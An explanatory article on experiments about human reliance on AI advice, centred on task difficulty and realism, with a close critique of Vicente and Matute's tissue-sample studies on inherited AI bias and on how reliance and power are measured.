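# Task difficulty and realism in experiments on AI advice

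## What do studies of AI advice measure, and what makes one realistic?

Studies of AI advice are experiments in which people see an AI system's output while making a decision and can follow or ignore it. For example, a doctor might read a scan alongside a program's assessment, or an online volunteer might judge whether a hotel review is fake with a classifier's prediction on the screen. Much of the interest comes from fields like medicine and criminal justice. Lai, Chen and colleagues explained in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) that people in these fields can be inaccurate without assistance, but there are safety, ethical and legal concerns about fully automating their decisions.

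Two features of the task limit what researchers can learn from an experiment on AI advice. One is how often people get the answer wrong without help, because advice can only correct mistakes people would otherwise make. The other is how closely the task resembles the decision the researchers care about.

### The three scores

The experimenters start with a series of cases whose right answers they already know, such as biopsies with a confirmed diagnosis or photographs of birds that experts have labelled. They score people working alone, the AI working alone, and people who see the AI's advice. Some experiments use no AI system. Instead, the experimenters write the advice themselves and present it as an AI's output (simulated AI), which lets them choose where the advice goes wrong.

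The scores of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI all matter, as an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes the experiment, which used the same design for several tasks and an AI of the same accuracy in each. With the AI's advice, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on bird photographs. The AI alone scored 73% on each task. People with the AI therefore scored higher than the AI alone on the bird photographs, but on the hotel reviews, where they improved more, they would have done better to accept all its advice without reading the reviews.

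The field's terms come from comparing how people and AI perform alone and together. In an imaginary study with 100 yes-or-no cases, for example, people alone get 70 right, the AI alone gets 80, and people with the AI get 76.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate | The share of decisions people get wrong when they work without the AI | 30 wrong out of 100, or 30% |
| Augmentation | People with the AI do better than people alone | 76 against 70 |
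| Synergy | People with the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone | Absent at 76, since the AI alone gets 80; present at 85 |
| Overreliance | Following AI advice that is wrong | The AI errs on 20 cases and people follow it on 8 of them |
| Underreliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right | The AI is right on 80 cases and people reject its advice on 16 of them |
| Ceiling effect | Scores lie so close to the maximum that improvements or differences cannot show | People alone get 98 right, so perfect advice can add only 2 |
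| Floor effect | Scores lie so close to the minimum, or to chance, that differences cannot show | Guessing gives 50; beginners get 50 and trainees 51, so the test cannot separate them |

The joint score of 76 follows from the two kinds of misplaced reliance. The AI gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong. People reject 16 of the right answers and correct 12 of the wrong ones, so the joint score is 80 − 16 + 12 = 76. To beat the AI, people have to correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. If people alone are better than the AI, the joint score has to exceed their score too.

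The relevant comparison depends on whether the AI could be used alone. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, it may be enough to know whether people do better with the AI than without it (augmentation), as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI could do the job alone, a joint score below the AI's own gives little reason to keep a person involved.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average there was augmentation, because people with the AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but no synergy, because they did worse than whichever was better alone,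 the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

The average combines opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, though their data cannot show whether this is true. Whatever the explanation, an experimenter's choice of task and AI partly determines the result.

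More recently, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back through the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and put part of the blame on how the experiments were run. The typical study had one session with a median of 30 cases and no practice, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy appeared somewhat higher in those conditions (g = 0.12) than in those without feedback (g = −0.17), though neither figure clearly differed from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study varied feedback within its own design, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Still, a person who uses the same software for years has chances to learn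 its weak spots that a single session of 30 cases doesn't offer.

### When the advice appears

Berger and colleagues also list the timing of advice among the design choices that affect a result. In some experiments, including Cabrera's, participants see the case and the advice together and give a single answer. In others, they answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer.

The answer-first version records two answers per case, so the experimenters can see who switched and whether the switch helped. When a study records only one answer, agreement with the AI is harder to interpret. In the imaginary study, people followed the AI on 8 of its 20 mistakes, and their baseline error rate was 30%. If those 20 cases were about as hard as the rest, people would have got roughly 6 of them wrong without the AI, so perhaps only 2 of the 8 errors came from the advice. All 8 count as overreliance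 under the usual definition, but treating them all as harm done by the AI would then overstate the harm fourfold. A comparison with people who judged the same cases alone corrects for this on average, though it cannot identify which errors the advice caused.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice makes them commit to a view, and they may then look at the advice more critically, or more stubbornly, than they otherwise would. It also doesn't match some real settings. A doctor whose software marks up the scan as it opens, for example, never sees the scan without the marks. The better design depends on whether the researchers want to trace individual changes of mind or reproduce the conditions in which people will actually receive the advice.

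### Mundane realism and experimental realism

The tasks in this literature vary widely in realism. Lai and colleagues found experiments on predicting whether defendants will reoffend and on diagnosing disease, but also on choosing medicine for aliens and counting jelly beans in a picture. Invented tasks are useful because anyone can take part and the experimenters can control the factors that might confuse the result. However, Lai and colleagues warn that results from such tasks may not carry over to real applications.

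The alien task could be called "unrealistic" in more than one sense. Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished two of these senses in a 1968 handbook chapter, and Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025) restate the distinction in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*. Mundane realism is the degree to which the experimental situation resembles events outside the laboratory. Experimental realism is the degree to which participants take the situation seriously and are engaged by it.

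A study can have either without the other. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which two simulated players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Hardly anyone encounters this in daily life, yet people find it intensely unpleasant. In studies of AI advice, the alien-medicine game could absorb people completely if every answer affected their pay. Reading old mammograms on a hospital screen looks just like a radiologist's usual work, but a radiologist who knows that every patient was diagnosed years ago might not try as hard.

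Wilson and colleagues add psychological realism, the degree to which an experiment triggers the same mental processes as everyday life, and they rank mundane realism as the least important of the three. They cite a study in which Bostyn and colleagues gave participants 20 seconds to decide whether to let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button so that only one would. No mouse was shocked, but the participants believed the shocks were real. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of people who only read a description of the study said they would. Evidently, people can behave differently when they face a decision than when they read about it, even when the options are identical.

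Experiments on AI advice are meant to study how people weigh their own doubt against a machine's answer. Someone who sees the right answer at a glance has little doubt to weigh, so an easy task may lack psychological realism even if the screen, instructions and participants closely match those in real use.

External validity, which is distinct from all of these, is the extent to which a causal relationship found in one study holds for other people, places and times. Experimenters can build realism into a procedure, but they test external validity by repeating the study elsewhere. Stanley Milgram did this with his obedience experiments, in which he told participants to give a stranger electric shocks. He moved the study from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport to check whether the university's prestige explained the results, and compliance fell only slightly.

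Findings from very artificial tasks sometimes hold in everyday settings. Kvavilashvili and Ellis's 2004 review, *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, cites Jost, who found in 1897 that people remember lists of nonsense syllables better when they spread their practice over more days. Much later, Baddeley and Longman found the same advantage among postal workers learning to type postcodes. Realistic studies, on the other hand, can fail if researchers don't control what happens in them. Some memory researchers asked people to make a phone call or send a postcard at an agreed time during their daily lives, but could not rule out that some participants had used reminders or hadn't bothered to do the task.

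### Two meanings of ecological validity

Critics often say that artificial experiments lack ecological validity. The term now means the degree to which a study's task, people and setting match those it is meant to inform. The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced it in the 1940s with a different and much narrower meaning, which was how well a perceptible cue predicts a property of the world that a person cannot perceive directly.

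*The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer who judges a stranger's age. The observer cannot see age directly and has to infer it from cues such as grey hair. The correlation between grey hair and actual age is the ecological validity of that cue. Brunswik called the correlation between the cue and the observer's judgments cue utilization. The two can differ, because an observer may rely heavily on a poor cue or ignore a good one.

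AI advice is a cue in this sense. Suppose that half the cases in a study are positive and that the AI is right on 80% of both the positive and the negative cases. Its advice then has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. Brunswik called this correlation ecological validity, but it does not measure whether the study resembles a hospital. Overreliance and underreliance are problems of cue utilization.

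The newer meaning spread with complaints about laboratory research, including Ulric Neisser's 1978 address to a conference on memory. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace the confusion to a mix-up with representative design, Brunswik's separate demand that experimenters sample situations as carefully as they sample people. They consider the modern concept ill-formed, and complain that researchers use it to dismiss one another's experiments but seldom state which definition they mean or how they judged the study against it. One encyclopedia entry, *Realism, Experimental*, for example, gives "ecological validity" as another name for mundane realism. Kvavilashvili and Ellis instead split the term into representativeness and generalizability, consider the second more important, and conclude that ecological validity then differs little from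 external validity.

Schmuckler (2026), in *Ecological Validity*, is less concerned about the term's history, since he sees no problem in ideas changing as people work with them. But he too objects to researchers who use the term as a formality or to attack others. The two sides disagree less in practice than their dispute over the word suggests, because Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the particular context they are interested in, and the current definition is useless without that step. A study of AI advice can match or fail to match a specific task, such as a radiologist's decision about whether to recall a patient, but it cannot match "the real world" in general.

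An experiment can closely match the real task, people and setting and still differ in difficulty. If a researcher picks only the clear-cut scans from a hospital's archive, the scans are still real, but the doctors' baseline error rate might drop from 20% to 1%. Conversely, people may get a made-up task wrong about as often as doctors get the real one wrong. Difficulty is a concern in experiments where volunteers judged simulated tissue samples and made almost no mistakes without the AI, because it is unclear what the results show about decisions that people often get wrong.

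## What happened when people got AI advice on a diagnosis they could already make?

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, psychologists at the University of Deusto, reported the first of the tissue-sample experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). They wanted to know whether people copy the mistakes of a biased AI system and whether they keep making those mistakes once they work alone again. By bias they mean an error that recurs on the same kind of case. Adam and colleagues had already found that biased advice swayed both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies. As far as Vicente and Matute knew, nobody had checked what happens after the advice stops.

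### The task

Participants looked for signs of Lindsay Syndrome, a disease that Vicente and Matute invented so that nobody would already know about it. Each "tissue sample" was a square image of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, scattered at random. To make the diagnosis, participants only had to see which colour was more common. For some, a mostly dark sample meant the patient had the syndrome, and for the rest, a mostly light one did.

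The images came in six mixtures, from 80% dark cells down to 20%. A 40/60 image had 1,000 dark cells and 1,500 light ones. This is more even than an 80/20 split, but people can usually see which type is in the majority without counting.

Everyone practised on six images, first in order of difficulty and then in random order. Anyone who got fewer than five right in the second round repeated the practice. Vicente and Matute dropped people who failed again, along with anyone who later misjudged more than half of the images in the first phase of the task. Dropping people who can't do a task makes it look easier than it is, but they dropped only six people across three experiments, so this can't have made much difference.

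In the first experiment, about half of the participants then classified 60 images alone. The others classified the same images with a simulated AI's recommendation, a coloured label reading "positive" or "negative", above each one. The AI was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, which were the 40/60 images. Those ten all came after the first ten images, so that the advice would seem reliable at first.

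The simulated AI was 83% accurate, much less accurate than the people it was supposed to assist. Participants without advice made about one error each in 60 images, so good advice could prevent very few errors.

### Copied mistakes

Experiment 1 included 169 psychology students, 85 with advice and 84 without. On the ten 40/60 images, students made an average of 2.21 errors with advice and 0.69 without it. The paper's table has slightly lower error rates of 0.19 and 0.06, which would mean 1.9 and 0.6 errors out of ten. In both sets of figures, errors were about three times as common with advice. Both groups were almost always right on the other images.

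All 2.21 errors count as overreliance, but the comparison with students who worked alone suggests that the advice added only about 1.5. The standard deviation in the group with advice was 3.17, larger than the average. Since nobody can make fewer than zero errors, this suggests that many students made few or none while some followed the bad advice nearly every time.

Experiment 2 used the same 60 images with 199 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. They copied the AI more than the students had. Their error rate on the 40/60 images was 35% with advice and 6% without. Among people with advice, the error rate rose from the first five of these images to the last five. Vicente and Matute suggest that people checked the images less as they got used to the labels, perhaps because they were tired or had come to trust the AI. The labels were bright and simple, while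 judging an image took some effort.

If this is right, many of the errors came from people who had stopped looking carefully. A doctor who studies an unclear scan, remains unsure and follows the software's wrong advice makes an error for a different reason. The tissue-sample task can reveal lapses of attention, but it gives people little reason to be unsure.

Afterwards, 58% of the people with advice said they had noticed errors in it. People who made more errors themselves tended to rate the AI as more helpful and more accurate, which makes sense if they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

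### After the advice stopped

In Experiment 2, both groups then classified 25 more images without advice. People who had received advice earlier got 18% of the 40/60 images wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never received it. Vicente and Matute call this the inheritance of AI bias.

The experiment also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The majority rule gives no answer for these, so someone who guesses should put about half of them in each category. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category that the AI had wrongly assigned to the 40/60 images, while the others put 2.15 there. The difference is fairly small (0.37 standard deviations), but inattention alone wouldn't push people's guesses in the AI's direction. Some people who had worked with the AI seem to have learned from its labels to judge images this way.

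In Experiment 3, 197 people classified 40 images with advice and 40 without. One group had the advice first and the other worked alone first. Ten of the 40 images with advice were still 40/60 images, so the AI was now right only 75% of the time. Vicente and Matute expected working alone first to protect people from the bad advice, but it didn't.

| Group | Errors on 40/60 images in the first phase | Errors on 40/60 images in the second phase |
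|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 37%, with advice | 33%, without advice |
| Alone first | 7%, without advice | 37%, with advice |

People who had just classified 40 images almost perfectly got more than a third of the 40/60 images wrong once the AI's labels appeared. Those who had the advice first didn't improve significantly when it stopped. They put 3.72 of the five 50/50 images in the AI's preferred category, compared with 2.65 for the other group. Yet 80.7% of participants reported detecting mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

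Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that persisted. People may have needed time to go back to judging the images for themselves, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Experiment 3 favours the second. If people were only readjusting, the errors should have faded over the 40 images without advice, and they didn't. But in Experiment 2 the error rate fell by about half when the labels disappeared, so probably some people had learned the wrong rule while others had stopped checking.

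The 2023 paper also describes the AI's influence as long-term. That goes beyond the evidence, because the unassisted images came directly after the assisted ones and nobody tested the participants again on a later day. In a later version of the experiment, the whole 85-image task took about 14 minutes.

### Outside criticism and a repeat with medical students

Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* quoted researchers who had no part in the study. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, saw "real novelty" in the finding that people kept the bias after the AI was gone. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called the design "almost flawless" from a psychological point of view. But he pointed out that the study involved no trained medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software, so he thought it had very limited implications for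 doctors. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology agreed, and added that the study's premise was inconsistent with medical imaging.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, partly addressed this criticism by repeating the experiment with 86 medical students. They thought medical students might feel more responsible for a diagnosis and check the advice more carefully. Half the students received advice on the first 60 images, and nobody received any on the next 25. On the 40/60 images, the error rate was 35% with advice and 1% without. After the advice stopped, the error rate was 26% in the group that had received it and still 1% in the other group. The medical students did even better than the earlier volunteers when they worked alone, but with advice they copied the AI about as often.

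This makes it less likely that the original result came from a lack of interest in medicine. It is only weak evidence about doctors, though, because the students were in their first or third year, with an average age of 19.8, and the task needed no medical knowledge. Vicente and colleagues changed the participants but kept the invented disease, the coloured dots and the low baseline error rate.

Participants also got no feedback during the task on whether their answers were right. A student who saw the AI call every 40/60 sample positive might have concluded that the rule had an exception for close cases. That would be a reasonable inference about an unfamiliar disease, and it's different from accepting the labels without looking at the samples. Doctors, by contrast, can sometimes find out from a biopsy or a later scan that the software was wrong.

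The 2025 study found a small benefit where the advice was correct. The error rate on those images was below 0.5% with advice and about 1% without. After the AI was removed, the rate was below 0.5% for people who had received advice and about 2% for the control group. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as augmentation followed by a modest improvement in skill, and say the control group did so well that there was little room for larger effects.

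Even this small benefit is doubtful, for two reasons. A difference of one percentage point between two groups of 43 students could be statistically significant only if the test counted every answer separately, but answers from the same student aren't independent. The lasting improvement could also be another effect of the AI's bias, since someone who has learned to treat all close cases as mostly dark will get the 60/40 images right while getting the 40/60 images wrong. Neither doubt affects the main result, because a gap of 35% to 1% is far too large to depend on how one counts the answers.

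The second study isn't an independent replication, because Vicente and Matute co-wrote both studies and both use the same images. Glickman and Sharot, whom Vicente and colleagues cite, also found that people pick up biases from AI, in experiments with different tasks and participants. Those experiments support the general idea of inherited bias, but not the particular error rates in the tissue-sample task.

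### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning would reduce the copying. By then, Kwong and colleagues had described a group of clinicians whose own decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, which gave Vicente and Matute another reason to take inherited bias seriously.

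The new experiments used the same task, with 60 images in the first phase and 25 without advice in the second. In Experiment 1, all 175 participants were university students, and all received advice. Vicente and Matute told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave the third no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which they rounded to simplify the message.

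Experiment 2 replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. About half of the 198 participants, recruited from Prolific, saw the warning. The simulated AI now made its mistakes on the 60/40 images instead of the 40/60 ones. Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a control group that read the warning but received no advice.

The table gives the error rates on the ten images where the AI was always wrong and on the five images with the same mixture that participants later classified alone. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two equal-sized subgroups.

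| Experiment | Group | Error rate in the first phase | Error rate after the advice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Given no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | About 17% | About 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | About 30% | About 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
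| 3 | Warned, but never given advice | 4% | 6% |

The statistical evidence from Experiment 1 is weaker than the neat progression in its figures suggests. The group told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only on the last five of the ten images in the first phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that it's better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. But the two groups who received these messages didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that one wording works better.

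Experiment 2 gives the best support for warnings, since people who read one made significantly fewer errors overall. Experiment 3 didn't reproduce this reduction while the advice was on screen. The error rates of 32% and 35% weren't significantly different, and both were far above the control group's 4%. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the warning had a limited effect in this phase.

They think the warning did protect people afterwards. In the second phase, only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the control group. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly here either. A warning may reduce inherited bias, but this experiment is weak evidence for that, and both groups still tended to classify the 50/50 images the way the AI would have.

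Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 3, more than 80% of each group with advice said they had detected errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%. In Experiment 1, the students who received no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the three groups and still made the most errors. Participants who knew that roughly one label in five was wrong still had to look at the images to find out which, and on these images a careful look would nearly always have been enough.

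The control group in Experiment 3 got 13% of the 40/60 images wrong, perhaps because dark cells stand out and seem more numerous than they are, although earlier experiments with the same procedure hadn't found this. The AI's advice on these images was correct in this experiment, and the groups who received it got only 5% and 3% wrong. This is the clearest sign in the series that good advice helped, and it appeared on images where people working alone made more mistakes than usual.

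The participants may have treated the task as a question about coloured dots rather than a medical decision. Vicente and Matute expected people to resist the AI more when following it would mean missing a sick patient than when it would mean a false alarm. There was a hint of such a difference in Experiment 1, but no significant effect in Experiments 2 and 3. Doctors usually treat these two errors differently because the consequences differ. Vicente and Matute suggest that their participants, who were not medical experts, may have given both errors the same weight.

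### The authors' concession and reply

In 2023, Vicente and Matute presented the simplicity of the task as an advantage. Participants had a clear rule, expertise made no difference, and the control group showed that the AI's mistakes were noticeable. These features help establish cause and effect, because if people who see the AI's labels make errors that other people almost never make on the same images, the labels are the obvious explanation.

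By 2026 they also described the task as "relatively easy". They noted that people working alone in the 2023 experiments had error rates between 0% and 6%, depending on the kind of image, and could do the task well without assistance. They questioned whether anyone would use AI for such an easy task in the real world.

Vicente and Matute reply that organisations may introduce AI for reasons other than accuracy. An organisation may want to get through many more cases in less time, limit the effects of fatigue during long periods of concentration, or employ fewer people. An AI that is less accurate than its users could still be in use for any of these reasons. They add that workers may follow an AI against their own judgment even when a decision is easy, because they could be held responsible for a mistake made by contradicting it.

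This is a good answer to the question of whether people ever get AI advice on easy decisions, but the experiments didn't test the reasons it gives. Vicente and Matute counted errors but didn't examine whether the advice saved time. An employer who uses AI for speed would need to know both, since a much faster process might or might not justify a few extra errors. A session of about 14 minutes is also too short to show whether advice helps people who have been screening images all day.

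The argument about blame has a similar gap. The online participants in 2026 received about £1.30 for completing the task, and a wrong answer would not harm any patient or manager. If fear of blame makes people defer to AI at work, overreliance could be more common there than in these experiments. But someone responsible for real patients might check the images more carefully.

The reply also leaves open what happens when people often get a decision wrong by themselves. Vicente and colleagues had argued in 2025 that if a flawed AI can mislead people in such a simple task, it could do even more damage in a complex one, where its errors are harder to detect. That is plausible when the AI is wrong. But people also make more mistakes of their own in a complex task, and correct advice could prevent some of them, so the overall effect could still be positive.

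## Why can a task that people rarely fail not show whether advice helps?

When people rarely fail a task, good advice has almost no errors to correct, but bad advice can still turn right answers into wrong ones. An experiment using such a task can therefore have much more room to show harm from advice than benefit.

### What advice can add and take away

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and people answer each case before they see the AI's advice. Every case then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice are right. The table sorts the 100 cases of the imaginary study, in which people alone get 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. The counts hold if the AI is right on 80% of both the cases that people get right and those they get wrong.

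| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the advice can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Nothing, because they agree |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Help, if the person switches |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | Harm, if the person switches |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Nothing, because they agree |

With only two options, a person and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the advice can change the score only in the two middle rows. This gives an identity:

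accuracy with advice = h + b·r − c·(1 − s)

- h is people's accuracy alone.
- b is the share of cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right.
- r is how often people switch to the AI's answer in those cases.
- c is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong.
- s is how often people hold on to their own answer in those cases.

People in the imaginary study switched to the AI's answer in 8 of the 24 cases where it could help them (r = 1/3) and kept their own in 12 of the 14 where it could mislead them (s = 6/7). They gained 8 correct answers and lost 2, so advice raised their score from 70 to 76.

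Advice can raise accuracy by at most b, which cannot exceed 1 − h because it includes only cases that people get wrong. It is usually smaller than 1 − h because the AI gets some of the same cases wrong. Advice can lower accuracy by at most c, which cannot exceed the AI's error rate. As people approach a perfect score, b shrinks towards zero and c grows until it includes nearly every mistake the AI makes.

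### Chances to help and chances to mislead

The tissue-sample task comes close to this extreme. In the first phase of Experiment 2 in Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper, people without advice were wrong 6% of the time on the ten 40/60 images and 2% of the time on the ten 60/40 images. The AI was always wrong on the 40/60 images. People's error rates on the other 40 images all round to zero.

On the 50 images where the AI was right, a typical person working alone made about 0.2 errors, and those were the only answers the AI could have improved. On the ten images where it was wrong, the same person would have got about 9.4 right, and the AI could have misled them on any of those. Across all 99 people who worked alone, the AI could have corrected about 20 answers and spoiled about 930.

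The paper rounds its error rates to whole percentages, so the 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.45, while the 9.4 would barely change. Even at 0.45, there were about 20 chances to mislead for every chance to help.

People scored about 98.7% alone and 94.2% with advice from Vicente and Matute's AI, whose recommendations were 83.3% accurate. Even a perfect AI could have added only 1.3 percentage points to the score people got alone. If participants had accepted all of this AI's good advice and rejected all the bad, they would have scored 99.0%, a gain of a third of a point, or one more correct image for every five people. The possible gain was that small because three quarters of the few errors people made alone were on the same 40/60 images that the AI got wrong.

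Advice does more good than harm only if b·r is larger than c·(1 − s). With 0.2 chances to help and 9.4 to mislead, people would have to be more than 47 times as likely to switch to a right answer as to a wrong one. People with advice made about 2.9 more errors on the 40/60 images than people without it, which means the AI misled them on about 31% of the 9.4 chances. Even if they had always taken good advice, it would have outweighed the bad only if the AI had misled them on less than about 2% of those chances.

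The same behaviour could look helpful in another task. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad might switch to the AI's answer in a fixed fraction k of disagreements, whoever is right. Their score would change by k·(b − c). Because b − c equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's, their score would move a fraction k of the way towards the AI's. If k is 31% and the AI is 83.3% accurate, someone who scores 98.7% alone loses nearly 5 points, while someone who scores 70% alone gains about 4. Both use the advice in the same way, but it would appear to harm decisions in the first person's experiment and improve them in the second's.

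This follows from arithmetic. It doesn't predict how advice would affect accuracy on a harder task, because people may rely on advice more or less when a task is harder. But it means a fall in accuracy on an easy task is no evidence that advice would lower accuracy on a hard one.

### Measuring how people use the advice

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by measuring r and s separately. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) named r relative AI reliance (RAIR) and s relative self-reliance (RSR), terms now common in the field. Agreement alone can't show whether the advice changed anything, so they had participants answer before seeing the advice and left out cases where that first answer matched the AI's.

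Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI. About half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
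|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Relative AI reliance (r) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance (s) | 71.9% | 69.5% |

People who saw explanations switched to right advice more often than people who didn't, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). The two groups were about equally good at resisting wrong advice. Their final accuracy didn't differ significantly, so a study that reported only final accuracy would not have shown the difference in switching.

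The identity gets the direction of both changes right, but not their size. If the AI was wrong equally often on reviews that people got right and reviews they got wrong, the identity predicts a loss of 1.2 points without explanations and a gain of 0.7 with them. The actual changes were a loss of 1.6 and a gain of 2.5. The sizes probably differ because the published r and s are averages of each participant's own proportions. Some people may also have changed an answer that the AI had confirmed.

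On the same assumption, each participant had about 3.6 chances to be helped and 4.4 to be misled in only 16 reviews. An experiment like this can detect both effects. Its weakness is the task's difficulty, since people do barely better than chance on these reviews and may not know enough to judge the advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more recent experiment, also reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. Explanations raised the overall share of cases in which participants relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they didn't affect reliance on right and wrong advice differently enough to show that participants had become better at telling the two apart.

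*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines r and s into a single number by dividing r by 1 − s, which compares how readily people accept right advice with how readily they accept wrong advice. Advice improves accuracy exactly when this ratio is larger than c/b. In the hotel-review experiment, people had a ratio of about 1.05 without explanations and needed about 1.25 to benefit. With explanations, they had 1.27 and needed 1.17. In the tissue-sample task, people needed a ratio of 47, so even a ratio that would be high for the hotel-review task would be far too low.

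*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The identity needs an extra group of cases for these questions because they have more than two options, so a person and an AI can give different wrong answers. Switching between those answers doesn't change the score.

Some measures can make the tissue-sample results look like a success, even though the participants did worse than people without advice. Schemmer and colleagues call synergy "complementary team performance", but their formula for it tests only whether c·s is larger than b·(1 − r), which is the condition for beating the AI. The tissue-sample participants met that condition easily, because they resisted about 6.5 wrong labels each and had at most 0.2 right ones to reject.

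*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) also compares people's final decisions only with the AI's. It defines "complementarity" as final decisions that are better than they would be without human involvement, so a score of 94.2% with an 83.3% accurate AI shows complementarity. It also proposes a measure of reliance quality, which is 1 if people are as accurate as possible for the number of recommendations they followed and 0 if they are as inaccurate as possible. The tissue-sample participants score about 1, because they followed practically every right label and rejected only wrong ones. But people hardly ever reject right advice about images that anyone can classify, so following it is little evidence of how well they judge advice.

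More basically, r can be undefined on an easy task. Someone who makes no errors on the cases where the AI is right has no chance to switch from a wrong answer to a right one, so their r is zero divided by zero. If the tissue-sample participants had answered before seeing the labels, this would have happened to more than half of them.

Schemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that committing to a first answer may have anchored their participants and produced the low r. When people answer only once, as in the decisions that Schoeffer and colleagues study, researchers can't estimate r and s for each participant. They can estimate them for a whole group by comparing it with people who worked alone, as with the 31% above. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on people's unaided answers and using it to predict what each person would have said, though this would also be an approximation.

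Measuring reliance separately has become more common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used r and nine used s. It also found that researchers often ignore task difficulty when measuring reliance, and it recommends testing whether the measures give similar results when similar people do different tasks.

### How many decisions a study needs

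Even when a benefit exists, a study on an easy task may be too small to detect it. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The table applies this to several differences.

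| Error rate without advice | Error rate with advice | Independent decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | About 120 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | About 11,700 |
| 6% | 35% | Fewer than 30 |

In the top three rows, advice prevents half of all errors. This effect is much harder to detect when errors are rare, because the difference shrinks faster than the random variation around it. The bottom two rows come from the tissue-sample task. The 0.4% is the error rate of people alone on the images where the AI was right, and the last row is the harm on the 40/60 images. Detecting a halving of the errors on the first set of images would take about 400 times as many decisions as detecting the harm on the second.

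These numbers are for independent decisions, and 60 answers from one person aren't independent. A careful participant is likely to be careful on the next image too, and someone who has started copying the labels will probably keep copying them. Each person's later answers therefore add little to what the earlier ones showed.

In Vicente and Matute's data, the error rates of people with advice on the ten 40/60 images had a standard deviation of 0.39. If every answer had been independent, it would have been about 0.15. The variance was therefore nearly seven times as large as expected from independent answers, so the group's 1,000 answers on these images gave only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

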